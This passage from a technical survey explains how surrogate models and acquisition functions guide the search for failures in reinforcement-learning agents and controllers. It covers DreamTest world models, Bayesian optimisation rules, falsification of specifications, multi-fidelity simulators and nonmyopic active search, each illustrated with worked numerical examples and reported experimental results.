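| Genetic algorithm from training failures | 27 | 4 | 42 |

The last three methods use the network's predictions. Hill climbing makes small changes to one configuration and keeps the best result, while the genetic algorithm alters and recombines a population of configurations. In the versions shown, both start from configurations in which the agent failed during training and change the input that most influences the network's prediction.

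The network classified individual cases poorly. On held-out parking episodes, only 24% of those it labelled as failures were failures, and it detected 17% of all failures. It could still guide a search, because the search acts only on the highest-ranked cases. A hit rate of 13 in 100 is poor for a safety verdict but far better than the 1 in 100 that random testing achieved.

A classifier needs failures to learn from, but in a second experiment with easier training tasks, the parking log contained only 17 usable failures and the driving log only 13. Biagiola and Tonella therefore trained a network to predict how close each episode came to failing, measured in driving, for example, by how far the car strayed from the centre of the track. In driving, this led to 10 failures per 100 configurations, compared with 3 for the pass-or-fail classifier. For the Humanoid, the figures were 12 and 3, and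 for parking the two methods tied at 3. The measure of closeness to failure serves the same purpose here as the robustness value.

In the first experiment, simply rerunning parking configurations that had failed in training triggered 31 failures, more than either search found. Both searches start from such configurations, so some of the failures they found might be repeats of those already seen in training.

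### Simulating a run before running it

In *DREAMTEST*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) count a failure as new only if its configuration doesn't match one already recorded as failing in the training log. They also reran logged configurations with the fully trained agent, because it may have learned to handle situations in which it once failed. In their parking log, 71 configurations recorded as failures now passed and 20 recorded as passes now failed, which cut the failure rate from 2.6% to 1.4%.

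DreamTest replaces the classifier with a *world model*, a neural network that predicts how an episode will unfold step by step. The world model learns from every observation and action in the log, so it also learns how the agent tends to act, whereas a classifier like Indago's learns only from the starting configuration and the final outcome.

To score an untested parking layout, DreamTest first turns the layout into a starting state inside the model. It predicts the agent's first action, uses that to predict the next state, and repeats this until the simulated episode ends. At each step, the model also predicts the probability that the episode ends there and a failure score in case it does. The total score is

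Σ (probability that the episode ends at this step × failure score at this step)

Suppose a simulated episode has a 10% chance of ending at the first step. If it continues, it has a 50% chance of ending at the second, and otherwise it ends at the third. The probabilities of ending at each step are then 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. If the failure scores at those steps are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4, the weighted total is 0.02 + 0.36 + 0.18 = 0.56. DreamTest averages this total over several simulated episodes because the model is partly random.

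Xu and colleagues used versions of the same three tasks and gave each method 50 simulator runs, repeated ten times. The rivals included Indago's network, a network that predicts the severity of failures, a Gaussian process and two other standard regression methods. The researchers combined each with up to three search algorithms. In parking, DreamTest's best combination found 14.5 new failures on average, compared with 11.2 for the best rival combination. In driving, it found 12.2 compared with 6.8. On the Humanoid, it found 21.5 compared with 17.6, but this difference was not statistically significant. Random testing found fewer than one new failure in parking and in driving, and at most four on the Humanoid.

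These figures use the best search algorithm for each surrogate, which a designer wouldn't know in advance. In driving, DreamTest did best when it simply ranked 3,000 random tracks. When the researchers paired it with a genetic algorithm that started from known failures, it produced 36.8 failures per 50 runs, but 33 of them were exact repeats of failures in the log. The 42 driving failures in the Indago table came from the same kind of search, and Biagiola and Tonella counted every failure, so some of the 42 may be repeats too.

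A world model is most useful when the outcome depends on a long series of actions. Xu and colleagues compared their full world model with a simple classifier that used the model's internal description of each configuration but didn't simulate the episode. They scored how well each version ranked failures above passes, where 1 is perfect and a random order scores the failure rate. In driving, removing the simulation lowered the score from 0.393 to 0.177. On the Humanoid, the score barely changed, from 0.210 to 0.205, probably because the robot's starting posture largely determines whether it falls.

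The simulated episodes don't have to be accurate in every detail. In driving, the simulated car sometimes keeps going past the point where the real one crashes, which lowers the failure scores, but the worst tracks can still rank highest. Training one world model took between 20 minutes and an hour, and averaging ten models gave the best results. The comparison counts simulator runs rather than hours, so DreamTest has the greatest advantage when each run takes a long time.

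Both methods depend on a training log with thousands of episodes, which a designer who receives a finished agent may not have. Both search for the highest predicted failure score and have no equivalent of the Gaussian process's variance to show which kinds of configuration the log hardly covers. DreamTest's score isn't a calibrated probability, because its training data deliberately included more failures than the log contained.

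### Sudden changes and too many inputs

If an agent's behaviour changes abruptly, a Gaussian process can give a wrong prediction with a small standard deviation. In the example with two tests, a length scale of 3 gives a prediction of 0.53 at x = 1, halfway between them, with a standard deviation of only 0.08. Suppose the score stays at 1 until some threshold and then drops to 0, as it might if the robot switches to a different braking mode above a certain load. The true score at x = 1 is then either 1 or 0, and both are at least six standard deviations from the prediction. Nothing in the prediction would lead the search to test there, although that is where the switch happens. With a length scale of 1, the standard deviation is 0.59, and both possible scores are within one standard deviation of the prediction. Decision trees handle such jumps more naturally, because each question in a tree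 compares a value with a threshold.

Adding inputs causes a different problem because it puts almost every pair of scenarios far apart. Suppose each input runs from 0 to 1 and every length scale is 1. With three inputs, the average squared distance between two random scenarios is 0.5, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.78. With 47 inputs, as in the Humanoid task, the average is 7.8 and the correlation is 0.02. Each test then gives almost no information about a typical untested scenario, and the predictions stay close to the prior mean. Longer length scales restore the correlation, but the software has to learn from the data which of the 47 inputs should have them.

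DreamTest's comparison included a Gaussian process under the name "kriging", a term that *Gaussian Process Regression* traces to geostatistics. When Xu and colleagues used single models to rank random candidates, kriging found 1.2 new failures in parking, 8.4 on the Humanoid and 5.5 in driving, compared with 2.0, 11.6 and 4.2 for Indago's network. Kriging did worse on the first two tasks and better on the third, so its performance did not collapse even with 47 inputs on the Humanoid and 24 on each of the others. However, it was trained on 2,000 to 3,000 logged episodes, so the result is little evidence that it would work for someone who wants to vary 47 settings and can do only 50 runs.

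### When training luck looks like unexplored territory

The standard formula for noisy runs assumes the noise is the same for every candidate. Yu and colleagues list uneven noise among the complications that need an extended method. Uneven noise is a particular problem when the candidates are reward weights, because training the same agent twice with the same weights can produce two different policies.

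Cone, Owen and colleagues (2022) faced this problem at MIT Lincoln Laboratory in *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System*. Their agent tells an aircraft how to avoid another one, and its reward function penalises near mid-air collisions, alerts, reversals of an earlier instruction and ending an alert. They fixed the near-collision penalty at −1 and used a surrogate to search for values of the other three. They scored each setting by how often the trained agent had near-collisions, issued alerts and reversed its instructions, relative to an existing system, ACAS Xu.

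Because the results of training depended partly on chance, they trained three models for each setting, which took six hours, and kept the best one. They tested every model on 50,000 simulated encounters. For many settings, the three models behaved quite differently. With one set of weights, the three models issued alerts in 19%, 92% and 32% of encounters.

The search kept returning to these unstable regions. Its rule for choosing the next test favours settings with high variance, because high variance normally means that no one has tested nearby and that another run would reduce the uncertainty. Here the variance came from the random start of each training run, so further tests, at six hours per setting, could not remove it. Keeping the best of three models may have added to the problem. If results follow a bell curve, the best of three is on average about 0.85 standard deviations better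 than the mean, so a setting with erratic results looks better than a steady one with the same average.

Cone and colleagues responded by overriding some of the optimiser's choices by hand. They picked two settings that seemed stable and performed well, then tested six more, evenly spaced on the line between them. They also tested points near individual good settings, chosen by Latin-hypercube sampling, which covers the range of each input evenly. Finally, they compared the three models' alert rates for each of the five best settings and rejected the two settings where the rates varied most.

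One of the two settings this check rejected, with alert rates of 19%, 92% and 32%, was an endpoint of the line, which the researchers had chosen because it seemed stable. The other has practically the same weights as one of the six points on the line. Judging stability by eye had led the researchers back into the kind of region they were trying to avoid. They already had three results for each setting, so they could have given the surrogate a separate noise estimate for each, but they did not test this.

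The search covered 147 settings. In the final test, the chosen agent had near-collisions in 0.24% of encounters, compared with 0.62% for the agent with the original weights. It reversed its instructions 75% less often but issued alerts about 35% more often. ACAS Xu was still safer, with near-collisions in just under 0.1% of encounters. The researchers did not run the optimiser without their manual choices, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from the surrogate.

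## Choosing the next test: acquisition functions in Bayesian optimisation

Two acquisition functions can choose very different tests from the same surrogate's predictions.

In the two-test example, the length scale is 1 and the agent scored 1 at x = 0 and 0 at x = 2. Suppose the next test has to be at x = −1, x = 1 or x = 5. The candidate at −1 is next to the high score, and the one at 1 is midway between the two tests. The one at 5 is so far from both that its prediction is practically the same as before any testing, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

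### Rules that look for a high score

The *upper confidence bound* adds a multiple of the standard deviation σ to the predicted mean μ, and the search tests the candidate with the largest total:

UCB(x) = μ(x) + kσ(x)

The designer chooses k. At k = 0 the search ranks candidates by the mean alone, which is pure exploitation, and a larger k gives more weight to uncertainty. If low scores are the notable ones, as with the gap between robot and worker, the search subtracts kσ from the mean instead and tests the candidate with the lowest result.

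*Expected improvement* is the average amount by which a test would beat the best score so far, counting a failure to beat it as zero:

EI(x) = (μ − best) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), where z = (μ − best) / σ

φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of its area to the left of z. At x = −1, the mean is 0.62, the standard deviation is 0.79 and the best score so far is 1, so z is −0.38 / 0.79 = −0.48. Then Φ(z) is 0.31 and φ(z) is 0.35, so the expected improvement is −0.38 × 0.31 + 0.79 × 0.35, or about 0.16. Expected improvement rises with both the mean (exploitation) and the standard deviation (exploration), and there is no k to set.

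*Thompson sampling* leaves the choice partly to chance. Many curves are consistent with the two results, some more probable than others. The software draws one of these curves at random, finds its highest point and runs the test there:

next test = the x at which f(x) is highest, for one curve f drawn from the surrogate

An uncertain candidate's value varies widely between draws, so it is sometimes the highest even if its mean is low.

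| | x = −1 | x = 1 | x = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted mean | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Standard deviation | 0.79 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Upper confidence bound, k = 1 | 1.41 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Upper confidence bound, k = 2 | 2.20 | 1.72 | 2.00 |
| Upper confidence bound, k = 4 | 3.78 | 2.91 | 4.00 |
| Expected improvement over 1 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Chance that Thompson sampling picks it | 44% | 38% | 18% |

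The upper confidence bound picks x = −1 until k reaches about 3, and x = 5 after that. It never picks x = 1, where both the mean and the standard deviation are lower than at −1. Expected improvement ranks x = 5 slightly above x = 1. Although x = 1 is more likely to beat the best score (22% against 16%), its average gain when it does is smaller (0.34 against 0.53).

In *Towards Adaptive Training of Agent-based Sparring Partners for Fighter Pilots* (2016), Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues tried all three rules on a simulated pilot. They had difficulty with Thompson sampling once the search covered six or more settings, because the software has to draw each random curve in fine detail over the whole space. They cite the common criticism that the upper confidence bound requires someone to choose k, but they found a workable value without much trouble.

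### Variants of a known problem, or new territory

The choice of k matters more over several tests than over one. Suppose the test at x = −1 gives exactly the predicted 0.62. This removes the uncertainty there and slightly lowers the standard deviation at x = 1, to 0.54. With k = 1, the search stays close to what it has already found and next tests x = 1, where the total is 1.07 compared with 1.00 at x = 5. With k = 2, it moves away to x = 5, where the total is 2.00 compared with 1.61 at x = 1.

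In the warehouse, a search with a small k that has found one late-braking case will next test similar loads and walking speeds. It will probably find most of the dozen late-braking cases and reveal little about the rest of the list. A search with a large k will use its runs on unfamiliar combinations. Only these runs could find the other eight close passes, but there are 988 scenarios outside the late-braking group, so most of the runs will show nothing. A large uncertainty bonus at x = 5 doesn't mean anything notable is likely to happen there.

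Expected improvement favours uncertain tests more strongly as the best score rises. If a distant test had scored 3 and the three predictions stayed the same, x = 5 would have a higher expected improvement than x = −1, because only a prediction with a wide spread leaves much chance of beating 3. A result that only matches the best score counts as no improvement. In a search for the closest pass, a second problem in which the robot passes at 0.3 metres also counts as no improvement if an earlier run came within 0.2 metres.

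### Tests that improve the predictions

Sometimes the designer wants to know how the agent behaves across all the scenarios, or where its behaviour changes, more than they want to find one extreme case.

*Boundary sampling* tests the candidates whose chance of scoring above a threshold is closest to 50%. Suppose a score above 0.5 counts as notable. Under the surrogate, the chance of such a score is 56% for x = −1, 52% for x = 1 and 31% for x = 5, so the rule picks x = 1. This point lies between x = 0, where the agent scored above the threshold, and x = 2, where it scored below, and a continuous curve has to cross the threshold somewhere between them. In the warehouse, boundary tests near the late-braking cases would show at what load and walking speed the problem begins, which may be more useful to an engineer than another clip of it. But an untouched scenario there has only about a 2% chance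 of a close pass, so this rule would do little to find a new problem.

*BALD* (Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement) looks for tests that would settle a disagreement between different versions of the surrogate. It uses entropy, H, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome:

BALD(x) = H(average prediction) − average of H(each version's prediction)

Suppose four neural networks predict whether a scenario will end in failure. For one scenario, all four predict a 50% chance of failure. The average prediction has 1 bit of entropy and so does each network's own, so the BALD score, which is the difference between the two, is 0. One more run would not change the prediction the networks share. For another scenario, two networks predict 5% and two predict 95%. The average is again 50%, with 1 bit of entropy, but each network's own prediction has only 0.29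 bits. The BALD score is 0.71, so the search would run this scenario.

The aircraft-avoidance search described above needed a distinction like this because it kept returning to reward weights with erratic training results. BALD can make this distinction only if the surrogate estimates the noise separately for each candidate. If the surrogate is a single Gaussian process that has fixed settings and assumes equal noise everywhere, BALD picks the candidate with the largest standard deviation, which here is x = 5.

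That test is a waste if the agent will never face anything like x = 5. *EPIG* (expected predictive information gain) therefore starts from a list of target cases whose outcomes the designer wants to predict:

EPIG(x) = average, over the targets x*, of the information that a test at x gives about the outcome at x*

If all the targets lie between −1 and 1, the score at x = 5 has a correlation of less than 0.01 with the score at any target. EPIG therefore gives almost no value to a test at x = 5.

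### 2,331 trials on a robot arm

Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, compared rules of this kind on real hardware. Their agent was a version of π0, a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. They fine-tuned it for three tasks: picking up a block, setting a cup upright, and taking the lid off a pot to put a block inside. They varied the object's position on the table, the table's height and the camera's position.

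The researchers first ran every combination the arm could reach, which took 2,331 trials of about a minute each, or roughly 39 hours. They gave partial credit; in the block task, for example, the robot scored 0.5 for moving to within 10 centimetres of the block, 1.5 for touching it and 2 for grasping it. Because they had recorded every result, they could then run different searches offline and check the predictions against what the robot had done.

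Each search was limited to 100 trials, with the first 30 chosen at random. The researchers tried three surrogates: a Gaussian process, an ensemble of four neural networks, and a mixture density network, which predicts a blend of bell curves. They ran six pairings of these surrogates with BALD, EPIG and two simpler rules. One of the simpler rules tests wherever the standard deviation is largest, and the other picks the test expected to reduce total uncertainty most.

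Most of the searches needed only 60 to 80 trials to train a surrogate that predicted the robot's scores with the same average error as one trained on 100 random trials. On a measure that also rewards well-calibrated uncertainty estimates, they needed only 35 to 50. Their results also varied less between repeats, which is useful to a team that can run only one evaluation. The best pairing of surrogate and acquisition function was the ensemble with BALD.

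Random testing still performed well, and some pairings only matched it. The random trials were always used to fit a Gaussian process, so part of the ensemble's advantage may come from the surrogate rather than the choice of tests. The replay also relies on the robot behaving the same way when it repeats a trial, which Liao and colleagues say it usually did. The main limitation is that they measured how well the surrogate predicted scores but not how many failures each search found. A designer who wants clips of failures would need that number as well.

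A designer could use the predictions to see what affected the policy's performance. They showed that the policy was most sensitive to the object's position, slightly less to the camera and least to the height of the table. It also did much worse on the lowest table than on the highest, even though the researchers had collected equal numbers of training demonstrations for both.

### Searching for a broken rule

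*Falsification* is the search for a *counterexample*, a scenario in which the agent violates its specification. When scenarios are scored by robustness, any scenario that scores below zero is a counterexample.

Silvetti, Policriti and Bortolussi (2017), in *An Active Learning Approach to the Falsification of Black Box Cyber-Physical Systems*, search for any counterexample, not just the worst one. Their software spreads candidates over the whole space and uses a Gaussian process to calculate each one's chance of a negative robustness value. It then picks one to run at random in proportion to those chances, so a candidate with a 20% chance is four times as likely to be picked as one with a 5% chance.

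They tested this on a simulated car with an automatic gearbox, where the search controls the throttle and brake over 30 seconds. Under one rule, if the engine stays at or below 4,000 revolutions per minute, the car must not exceed 75 kilometres per hour in the first 10 seconds. The method needed 8.5 simulations on average to break this rule, while a search based on the upper confidence bound needed 13.6 and the best method in an existing toolbox, S-TaLiRo, needed 43.1. For an easier rule, the three figures were 4.4, 4.2 and 5.2, so a more sophisticated search gains little when counterexamples are common. The method also took more computing time, about 9 seconds on the harder rule against 4 to 5 for its rivals. In the warehouse, where each run takes ten minutes, those extra seconds would not matter, and needing 35 fewer runs than S-TaLiRo would save almost six hours.

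A scenario in which A never happens trivially satisfies a rule of the form "if A, then B", so it does not test the rule. For a rule limiting the car's speed while the engine is turning slowly, only 43% of the upper-confidence-bound search's runs met the engine condition. Silvetti and colleagues raised the share to 87% by first looking for inputs that met this condition and then searching among them. No input could break this particular rule, but more of the runs tested it.

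A specification with several parts causes another problem. If the warehouse robot must keep half a metre from people and stay below one metre per second, the robustness value is the smaller of the two margins. Each margin may change smoothly with the load, but the smaller of the two has a sharp corner where one margin drops below the other, and a smooth kernel fits corners badly.

*Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization* (Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) avoids the corner by giving each part of the specification its own Gaussian process. The method calculates a lower bound for each part, the mean minus k standard deviations, and then combines these bounds as the specification combines the parts. Suppose the Gaussian processes predict a distance margin of 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a speed margin of 0.3 with a standard deviation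 of 0.2. With k = 2, the lower bounds are 0.2 and −0.1. The specification joins the two parts with "and", so the combined bound is the smaller one, −0.1, and the scenario is worth testing because it might break the speed limit.

In a toy problem built from a sine and a cosine, the search with two surrogates found the lowest point in about five steps in all 15 attempts. The search with a single surrogate took more than 35 steps and failed in five of the 15. The researchers then tested trained controllers in simulation, with 200 runs per search and ten repeats. In a task where a small car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, searches with separate surrogates found many more counterexamples than random testing did. For one of the two controllers, searches with a single surrogate for the whole specification found fewer counterexamples than random testing, so guiding a search with a badly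 fitting model can be worse than not guiding it at all.

The lower bound can also show when to stop. Ghosh and colleagues prove that if it is above zero for every possible scenario, the agent satisfies the specification with high probability. The proof assumes a known limit on how sharply each part of the specification can vary, and a robot that switches braking modes at some threshold might break that assumption.

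### Mixing cheap and expensive simulators

Designers often have a fast, rough simulator as well as a slow, accurate one. Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2022), in *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, let the search choose which simulator to use for each test as well as which scenario to run. The method is *multi-fidelity*, meaning that it combines simulators of different accuracy, and it links them with one equation:

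accurate robustness = η × rough robustness + gap

The software estimates the number η from the results, and a second Gaussian process models the gap. A rough result therefore shifts the prediction for the accurate simulator, but by less than an accurate result would.

The acquisition function is *entropy search*. It measures how much a test would reduce the uncertainty about where the worst scenario lies, and divides that by the resources the test uses. For example, an accurate run that uses 5 units and would give 0.5 bits yields 0.1 bits per unit. A rough run that uses 1 unit and would give 0.2 bits yields twice as much per unit, so the search uses the rough simulator.

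The paper set these costs at 5 and 1 and tested the searches on three control tasks, with 25 to 35 steps per search and 15 random starts. The rough simulator either had noisy sensors or rounded its numbers to two decimal places. The mixed search needed 10% to 24% fewer accurate runs than an ordinary one. But in a Moon-landing task, the ordinary search reached an average worst value of −0.55, while the two mixed versions reached only −0.36 and −0.49.

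A violation found in a rough simulator may not be real, so Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2024), in *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems*, checked which counterexamples were. They also measured the cost ratio between simulators instead of assuming it. This is the ratio of their running times multiplied by the similarity of their trajectories. If one simulator runs ten times faster than the other and the similarity is 0.5, the cost ratio is 5. The table gives the measured ratios and shows how the search divided its 200 runs when it had two simulators.

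| Task | Cost of an accurate run, in rough runs | Share of runs on the accurate simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 20.8 | 23% |
| Landing on the Moon | 4.5 | 27% |
| Motorway driving | 14.5 | 11% |
| Merging into traffic | 2.6 | 8% |
| Driving round a roundabout | 27.2 | 13% |

Searches that mixed two or three simulators reduced the average computation needed to find each real counterexample in all five tasks, by 3% to 70%. The reduction was largest where the rough simulator needed little computation or behaved much like the accurate one.

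A mixed search can use less computer time per real violation and still find fewer violations overall. In four of the five tasks, 200 accurate runs found more real violations than 200 mixed ones. On the motorway, the 200 mixed runs took about as much computer time as 34 accurate runs, but the time per real violation was only 26% lower, which implies that they found roughly a quarter as many violations as 200 accurate runs. The mixed search suits a designer who is short of computer time, whereas one who has time for 200 accurate runs would see more violations with those.

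### Running the same scenario more than once

When a scenario's outcome depends partly on chance, a single run can make the surrogate inaccurate. Israelsen and colleagues had this problem in simulated air combat, where weather, sensor noise and delayed reactions made results vary widely. They adjusted how fast an artificial pilot approached the enemy and how long it waited between locking on to the target and firing. The score was the time the pilot took to shoot down the enemy. If the pilot was shot down instead, the score was more than 300 seconds, and it was higher the earlier this happened.

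The searches chose 1, 3 or 5 settings in each round and ran each one 1, 3, 5 or 10 times. To choose several settings at once, one of the rules takes the most promising setting, recalculates the uncertainty as if it had already been tested, and picks the next. This doesn't require any results because a Gaussian process's variance depends only on which settings are tested.

After about 500 runs, searches that combined repeats with several settings per round agreed more closely on the best settings than searches that ran one test at a time. Neither repeats alone nor multiple settings alone were clearly better. The researchers also compared the surrogates with a reference map based on several thousand runs. In two hours of computing, three repeats at each of three settings gave a closer match than single runs. The researchers tried each combination only four times and judged the match from plots,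 so the ranking of particular combinations is uncertain.

Running the same setting ten times gave the Gaussian process nearly identical rows of data. This made its kernel matrix hard to invert, and some searches stopped early. Entering the average of the repeats as one result should avoid this.

The better map showed two broad regions where a slower approach and a moderate delay worked well, and poor results at high speed. Recordings of individual fights then explained the poor results. The missile needed the aircraft to stay locked on to its target, but a fast-approaching pilot lost the lock after firing and could not regain it. The surrogates from single runs were a less reliable guide to where to look.

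Averages can also hide what a designer is looking for. Suppose a warehouse scenario has an average gap of 0.8 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres from one run to the next. About 7% of runs will then contain a close pass, with a gap below half a metre. A single run will usually not include one, and the average of three runs will almost never be that low. The surrogate could predict the average correctly and the designer would still not learn about the close passes. The software should therefore record the worst result, or the share of runs with a close pass, alongside the average.

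### When the worst case makes a poor set of clips

The lowest robustness value shows how bad the agent's behaviour can get. The algorithm of Ghosh and colleagues returns only the worst result it found. A designer with time to review ten clips needs nine more, but if the worst case so far is, for example, late braking, a search for something worse will mostly find more late braking.

The worst cases may not be the most useful ones for repairs either. In a follow-up experiment, Liao and colleagues collected new demonstrations to retrain their robot. One version used failures they had observed during testing. The other used the configurations with the lowest scores that the surrogate predicted with high certainty, whether or not anyone had tested them. In the cup task, the predicted failures were worse, averaging 0.23 out of 3 compared with 0.50 for the observed ones. But retraining on the observed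 failures raised the average score over all 108 configurations by 0.61, compared with 0.45 for the predicted ones. Retraining on the observed failures also worked better in the pot task. Both versions improved the chosen configurations by similar amounts, but the improvement spread further to other configurations when the robot was retrained on observed failures. The experiment made only one attempt on each of two tasks, so it is weak evidence about which failures to fix first.

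Silvetti and colleagues suggested one remedy as future work. Their software would record the areas it had already visited and spread its counterexamples evenly over the region where the rule fails.

A 2026 proposal called pragmatic curiosity instead combines information gain and preferred outcomes in a single criterion, so the search can choose a test for what it would teach or for what it would probably show. For example, suppose the search scores each scenario by adding the chance of a close pass to w times the information it would give about the other scenarios. One scenario has a 30% chance of a close pass and would give 0.1 bits, while a second has a 5% chance and would give 0.6 bits. The search runs the first when w is below 0.5 and the second when w is above 0.5. Someone has to choose w, just as someone has to choose k. The sum also scores each test separately, so it cannot determine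 which ten clips the designer should watch together.

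## Active search: finding as many notable behaviours as possible

Active search chooses runs to find as many close passes as possible within the night's 50, counting each close pass equally. Bayesian optimisation with expected improvement credits a second close pass only if it is closer than the first.

Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2012), in *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying*, start from a fixed list of candidates. Some are *targets*, with a label of 1, and the rest have a label of 0. The search learns a candidate's label only by testing it, and it has a fixed number of tests. Its *utility*, the quantity it tries to make as large as possible, is the number of targets it has found by the end. (The paper also covers active surveying, which estimates how common the targets are.)

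Under this utility, an accurate surrogate is valuable only if it leads to more targets. A rule such as BALD, by contrast, might spend half the night improving the surrogate's predictions about scenarios in which the robot never comes near anyone.

### Working back from the last test

The surrogate gives every untested candidate x a probability P(x) of being a target. When only one test is left, its result can't inform any later choice, so the best choice is the candidate with the highest P(x).

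With two tests left, the first result can change which candidate is best for the second. The expected number of finds from testing x first is

V₂(x) = P(x) + average of the highest remaining probability after seeing x's label

The average covers the two possible labels, weighted by how likely each is. P(x) is the exploitation part. The other term is the expected number of finds from the last test, and it is larger if x's label could reveal a very likely target elsewhere. With three tests left, the second term becomes the average of the highest V₂. Repeating this step back to the first test of the night is called *backward induction*. For a given surrogate, no other rule has a higher expected number of finds.

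Looking many tests ahead takes too much computing. For each test ahead, the calculation has to consider every candidate and both possible labels, so the work grows as (2n)^ℓ for n candidates and ℓ tests. With 1,000 warehouse scenarios, looking two tests ahead means considering about 4 million combinations, looking three ahead means 8 billion, and looking all 50 ahead would mean about 10¹⁶⁵.

Practical rules therefore choose each test as if the search were about to end. The *one-step* or *greedy* rule treats every test as the last and picks the one with the highest probability. The *two-step* rule treats every test as the second to last and picks the one with the highest V₂. Rules that plan only a few tests ahead are called *myopic*.

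### Three candidates and two tests

Suppose a search has two tests and three candidates. Candidate A has a 50% chance of being a target, independently of the others. B1 and B2 each have a 45% chance and always share a label, like two neighbouring scenarios in which the robot brakes the same way.

The greedy rule tests A first. The result gives no information about the other two, so the rule tests B1 next, for an expected total of 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95 finds.

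Now suppose the search tests B1 first. If B1 is a target, B2 must be one as well, and the search finishes with two finds. If B1 is not a target, neither is B2, and the search uses its last test on A. The expected number of finds is

0.45 × 2 + 0.55 × 0.5 = 1.175

If B1 is not a target, both searches test A and B1, so they find the same number of targets. The whole gain comes from the case where B1 is a target. The search that began with B1 can then test B2, which is a certain find, instead of A, which has a 50% chance of being one. The expected gain is 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.225 finds, which is the difference between the two totals.

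The two-step rule chooses B1, the less likely candidate, because B1's result will improve the next choice. It explores this way even though its formula contains no bonus for uncertainty and no k to set. If there were only one test, the same reasoning would lead to A, so exploration stops by itself as the budget runs out.

### How much looking ahead can matter

Garnett and colleagues prove that a rule with a longer horizon can beat one with a shorter horizon by any factor. For example, for some list of candidates and some budget, the rule with the longer horizon finds more than 1,000 times as many targets on average.

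The proof uses groups of candidates that share a label. Suppose a list has 100 isolated candidates, each with a 2% chance of being a target, and 100 groups of 100 candidates, each group with a 1.9% chance of consisting entirely of targets. With 100 tests, the greedy rule tests only the isolated candidates, because 2% is higher than 1.9%, and finds two targets on average. The two-step rule tests one candidate from each group until it finds a target, then spends its remaining tests on that group. It finds about 56 targets on average. But the two-step rule scores a linked pair the same as a group of 100 when both are equally likely to be targets, so enough slightly more likely pairs would keep it from testing the large groups.

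Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues (2017) prove in *Efficient Nonmyopic Active Search* that no polynomial-time rule can guarantee any fixed fraction of the finds that the optimal rule would make. In their construction, a small secret set of candidates encodes the location of a large group of targets, and a rule this fast almost never finds the secret set. An agent's failures are unlikely to be arranged this way, so the theorem is no reason to give up on fast rules, but it does mean that the case for any of them has to rest on experiments.

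### Predictions from nearest neighbours

The optimal policy works with any surrogate that supplies probabilities. In their experiments, Garnett and colleagues used a *nearest-neighbour* model, which looks at the k candidates most similar to x and counts the results of those already tested:

P(x) = (γ + targets among x's tested neighbours) / (1 + number of x's tested neighbours)

The probability for a candidate with no tested neighbours, γ, is set to 0.1. If the simulator has run three of a warehouse scenario's neighbours and two had close passes, the scenario's probability is (0.1 + 2) / (1 + 3), or 0.525.

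This model doesn't give a standard deviation as a Gaussian process does, but a rule that looks ahead can still account for how much evidence each probability is based on. Suppose one scenario has no tested neighbours, and another has ten, one of which had a close pass. Both have a probability of 0.1. A new close pass nearby would raise the first to 0.55 but the second only to 0.175. The greedy rule treats the two the same, while a two-step rule can take into account that a result near the first would change the probabilities more.

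The model also makes it possible to skip most of the calculation. A label of 0 never raises another candidate's probability, and there is a limit to how far one new target can raise it. Suppose testing the most likely candidate first is worth 0.95 finds over two tests. No candidate has a probability above 0.5, and one new target could raise a probability to at most 0.7. A candidate with a probability of 0.3 is then worth at most

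0.3 × (1 + 0.7) + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.86

so the software can discard it without working out its exact value. On a list of 38,079 research papers, this pruning reduced the time for a single three-step decision from an estimated 146 days to 15 seconds. A four-step decision still took about 12 minutes, and a search has to make hundreds of decisions.

### Planning for the whole remaining budget

Jiang and colleagues replace the deep lookahead with a simplification. They calculate the effect of the next test exactly, then assume that the search will choose all its remaining tests at once. It would pick the most probable candidates, so the number of finds it expects is the sum of their probabilities:

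score of x = P(x) + average of the sum of the r highest probabilities after seeing x's label

Here r is the number of tests left after x. The method is called *efficient nonmyopic search*, or ENS.

Suppose ten scenarios in an untested corner of the warehouse list all share a label and have a 10% chance of being close passes. Ten other scenarios are unrelated to one another and have a 30% chance each. With ten tests left, the two scores are

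unrelated scenario: 0.3 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.00

corner scenario: 0.1 + 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × (9 × 0.3) = 3.43

ENS therefore tests the corner scenario. A two-step rule would score the unrelated scenario at 0.60 and the corner scenario at 0.47, so it would not test the corner first, no matter how many tests were left. When only three tests remain, ENS also chooses the unrelated scenario, scoring it at 0.90 and the corner scenario at 0.84. For the last two tests of any search, ENS makes the same choices as the optimal policy.

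A plain version of ENS recalculates and sorts all the probabilities for every candidate, so the work grows roughly with the square of the list's length. In a test on drug compounds, pruning removed about 93% of the candidates and cut the time for each experiment from about a day to about an hour. *Amortized nonmyopic active search via deep imitation learning* (2024) describes ENS as still too slow for very large lists and for systems that have to choose within moments. Speed isn't a problem with 1,000 scenarios that take ten minutes each to run, but it would be with a list of millions of transcripts.

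### Targets found in experiments

Most experiments on active search use data unrelated to agents. Jiang and colleagues searched a list of 39,788 computer-science papers for the 2,190 from the NIPS conference, and a list of 118,678 alloys for the 4,746 that can form a metallic glass. All the labels were already on record, and the software revealed each one when a search selected that item. The table gives the average number of these targets found over 20 repeats.

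| Rule | Papers, 100 tests | Papers, 500 tests | Papers, 900 tests | Alloys, 100 tests | Alloys, 500 tests | Alloys, 900 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half random, then greedy | 19.7 | 104 | 176 | 48.6 | 243 | 427 |
| Greedy | 25.5 | 141 | 273 | 90.8 | 450 | 798 |
| Two-step | 24.9 | 155 | 287 | 91.0 | 452 | 802 |
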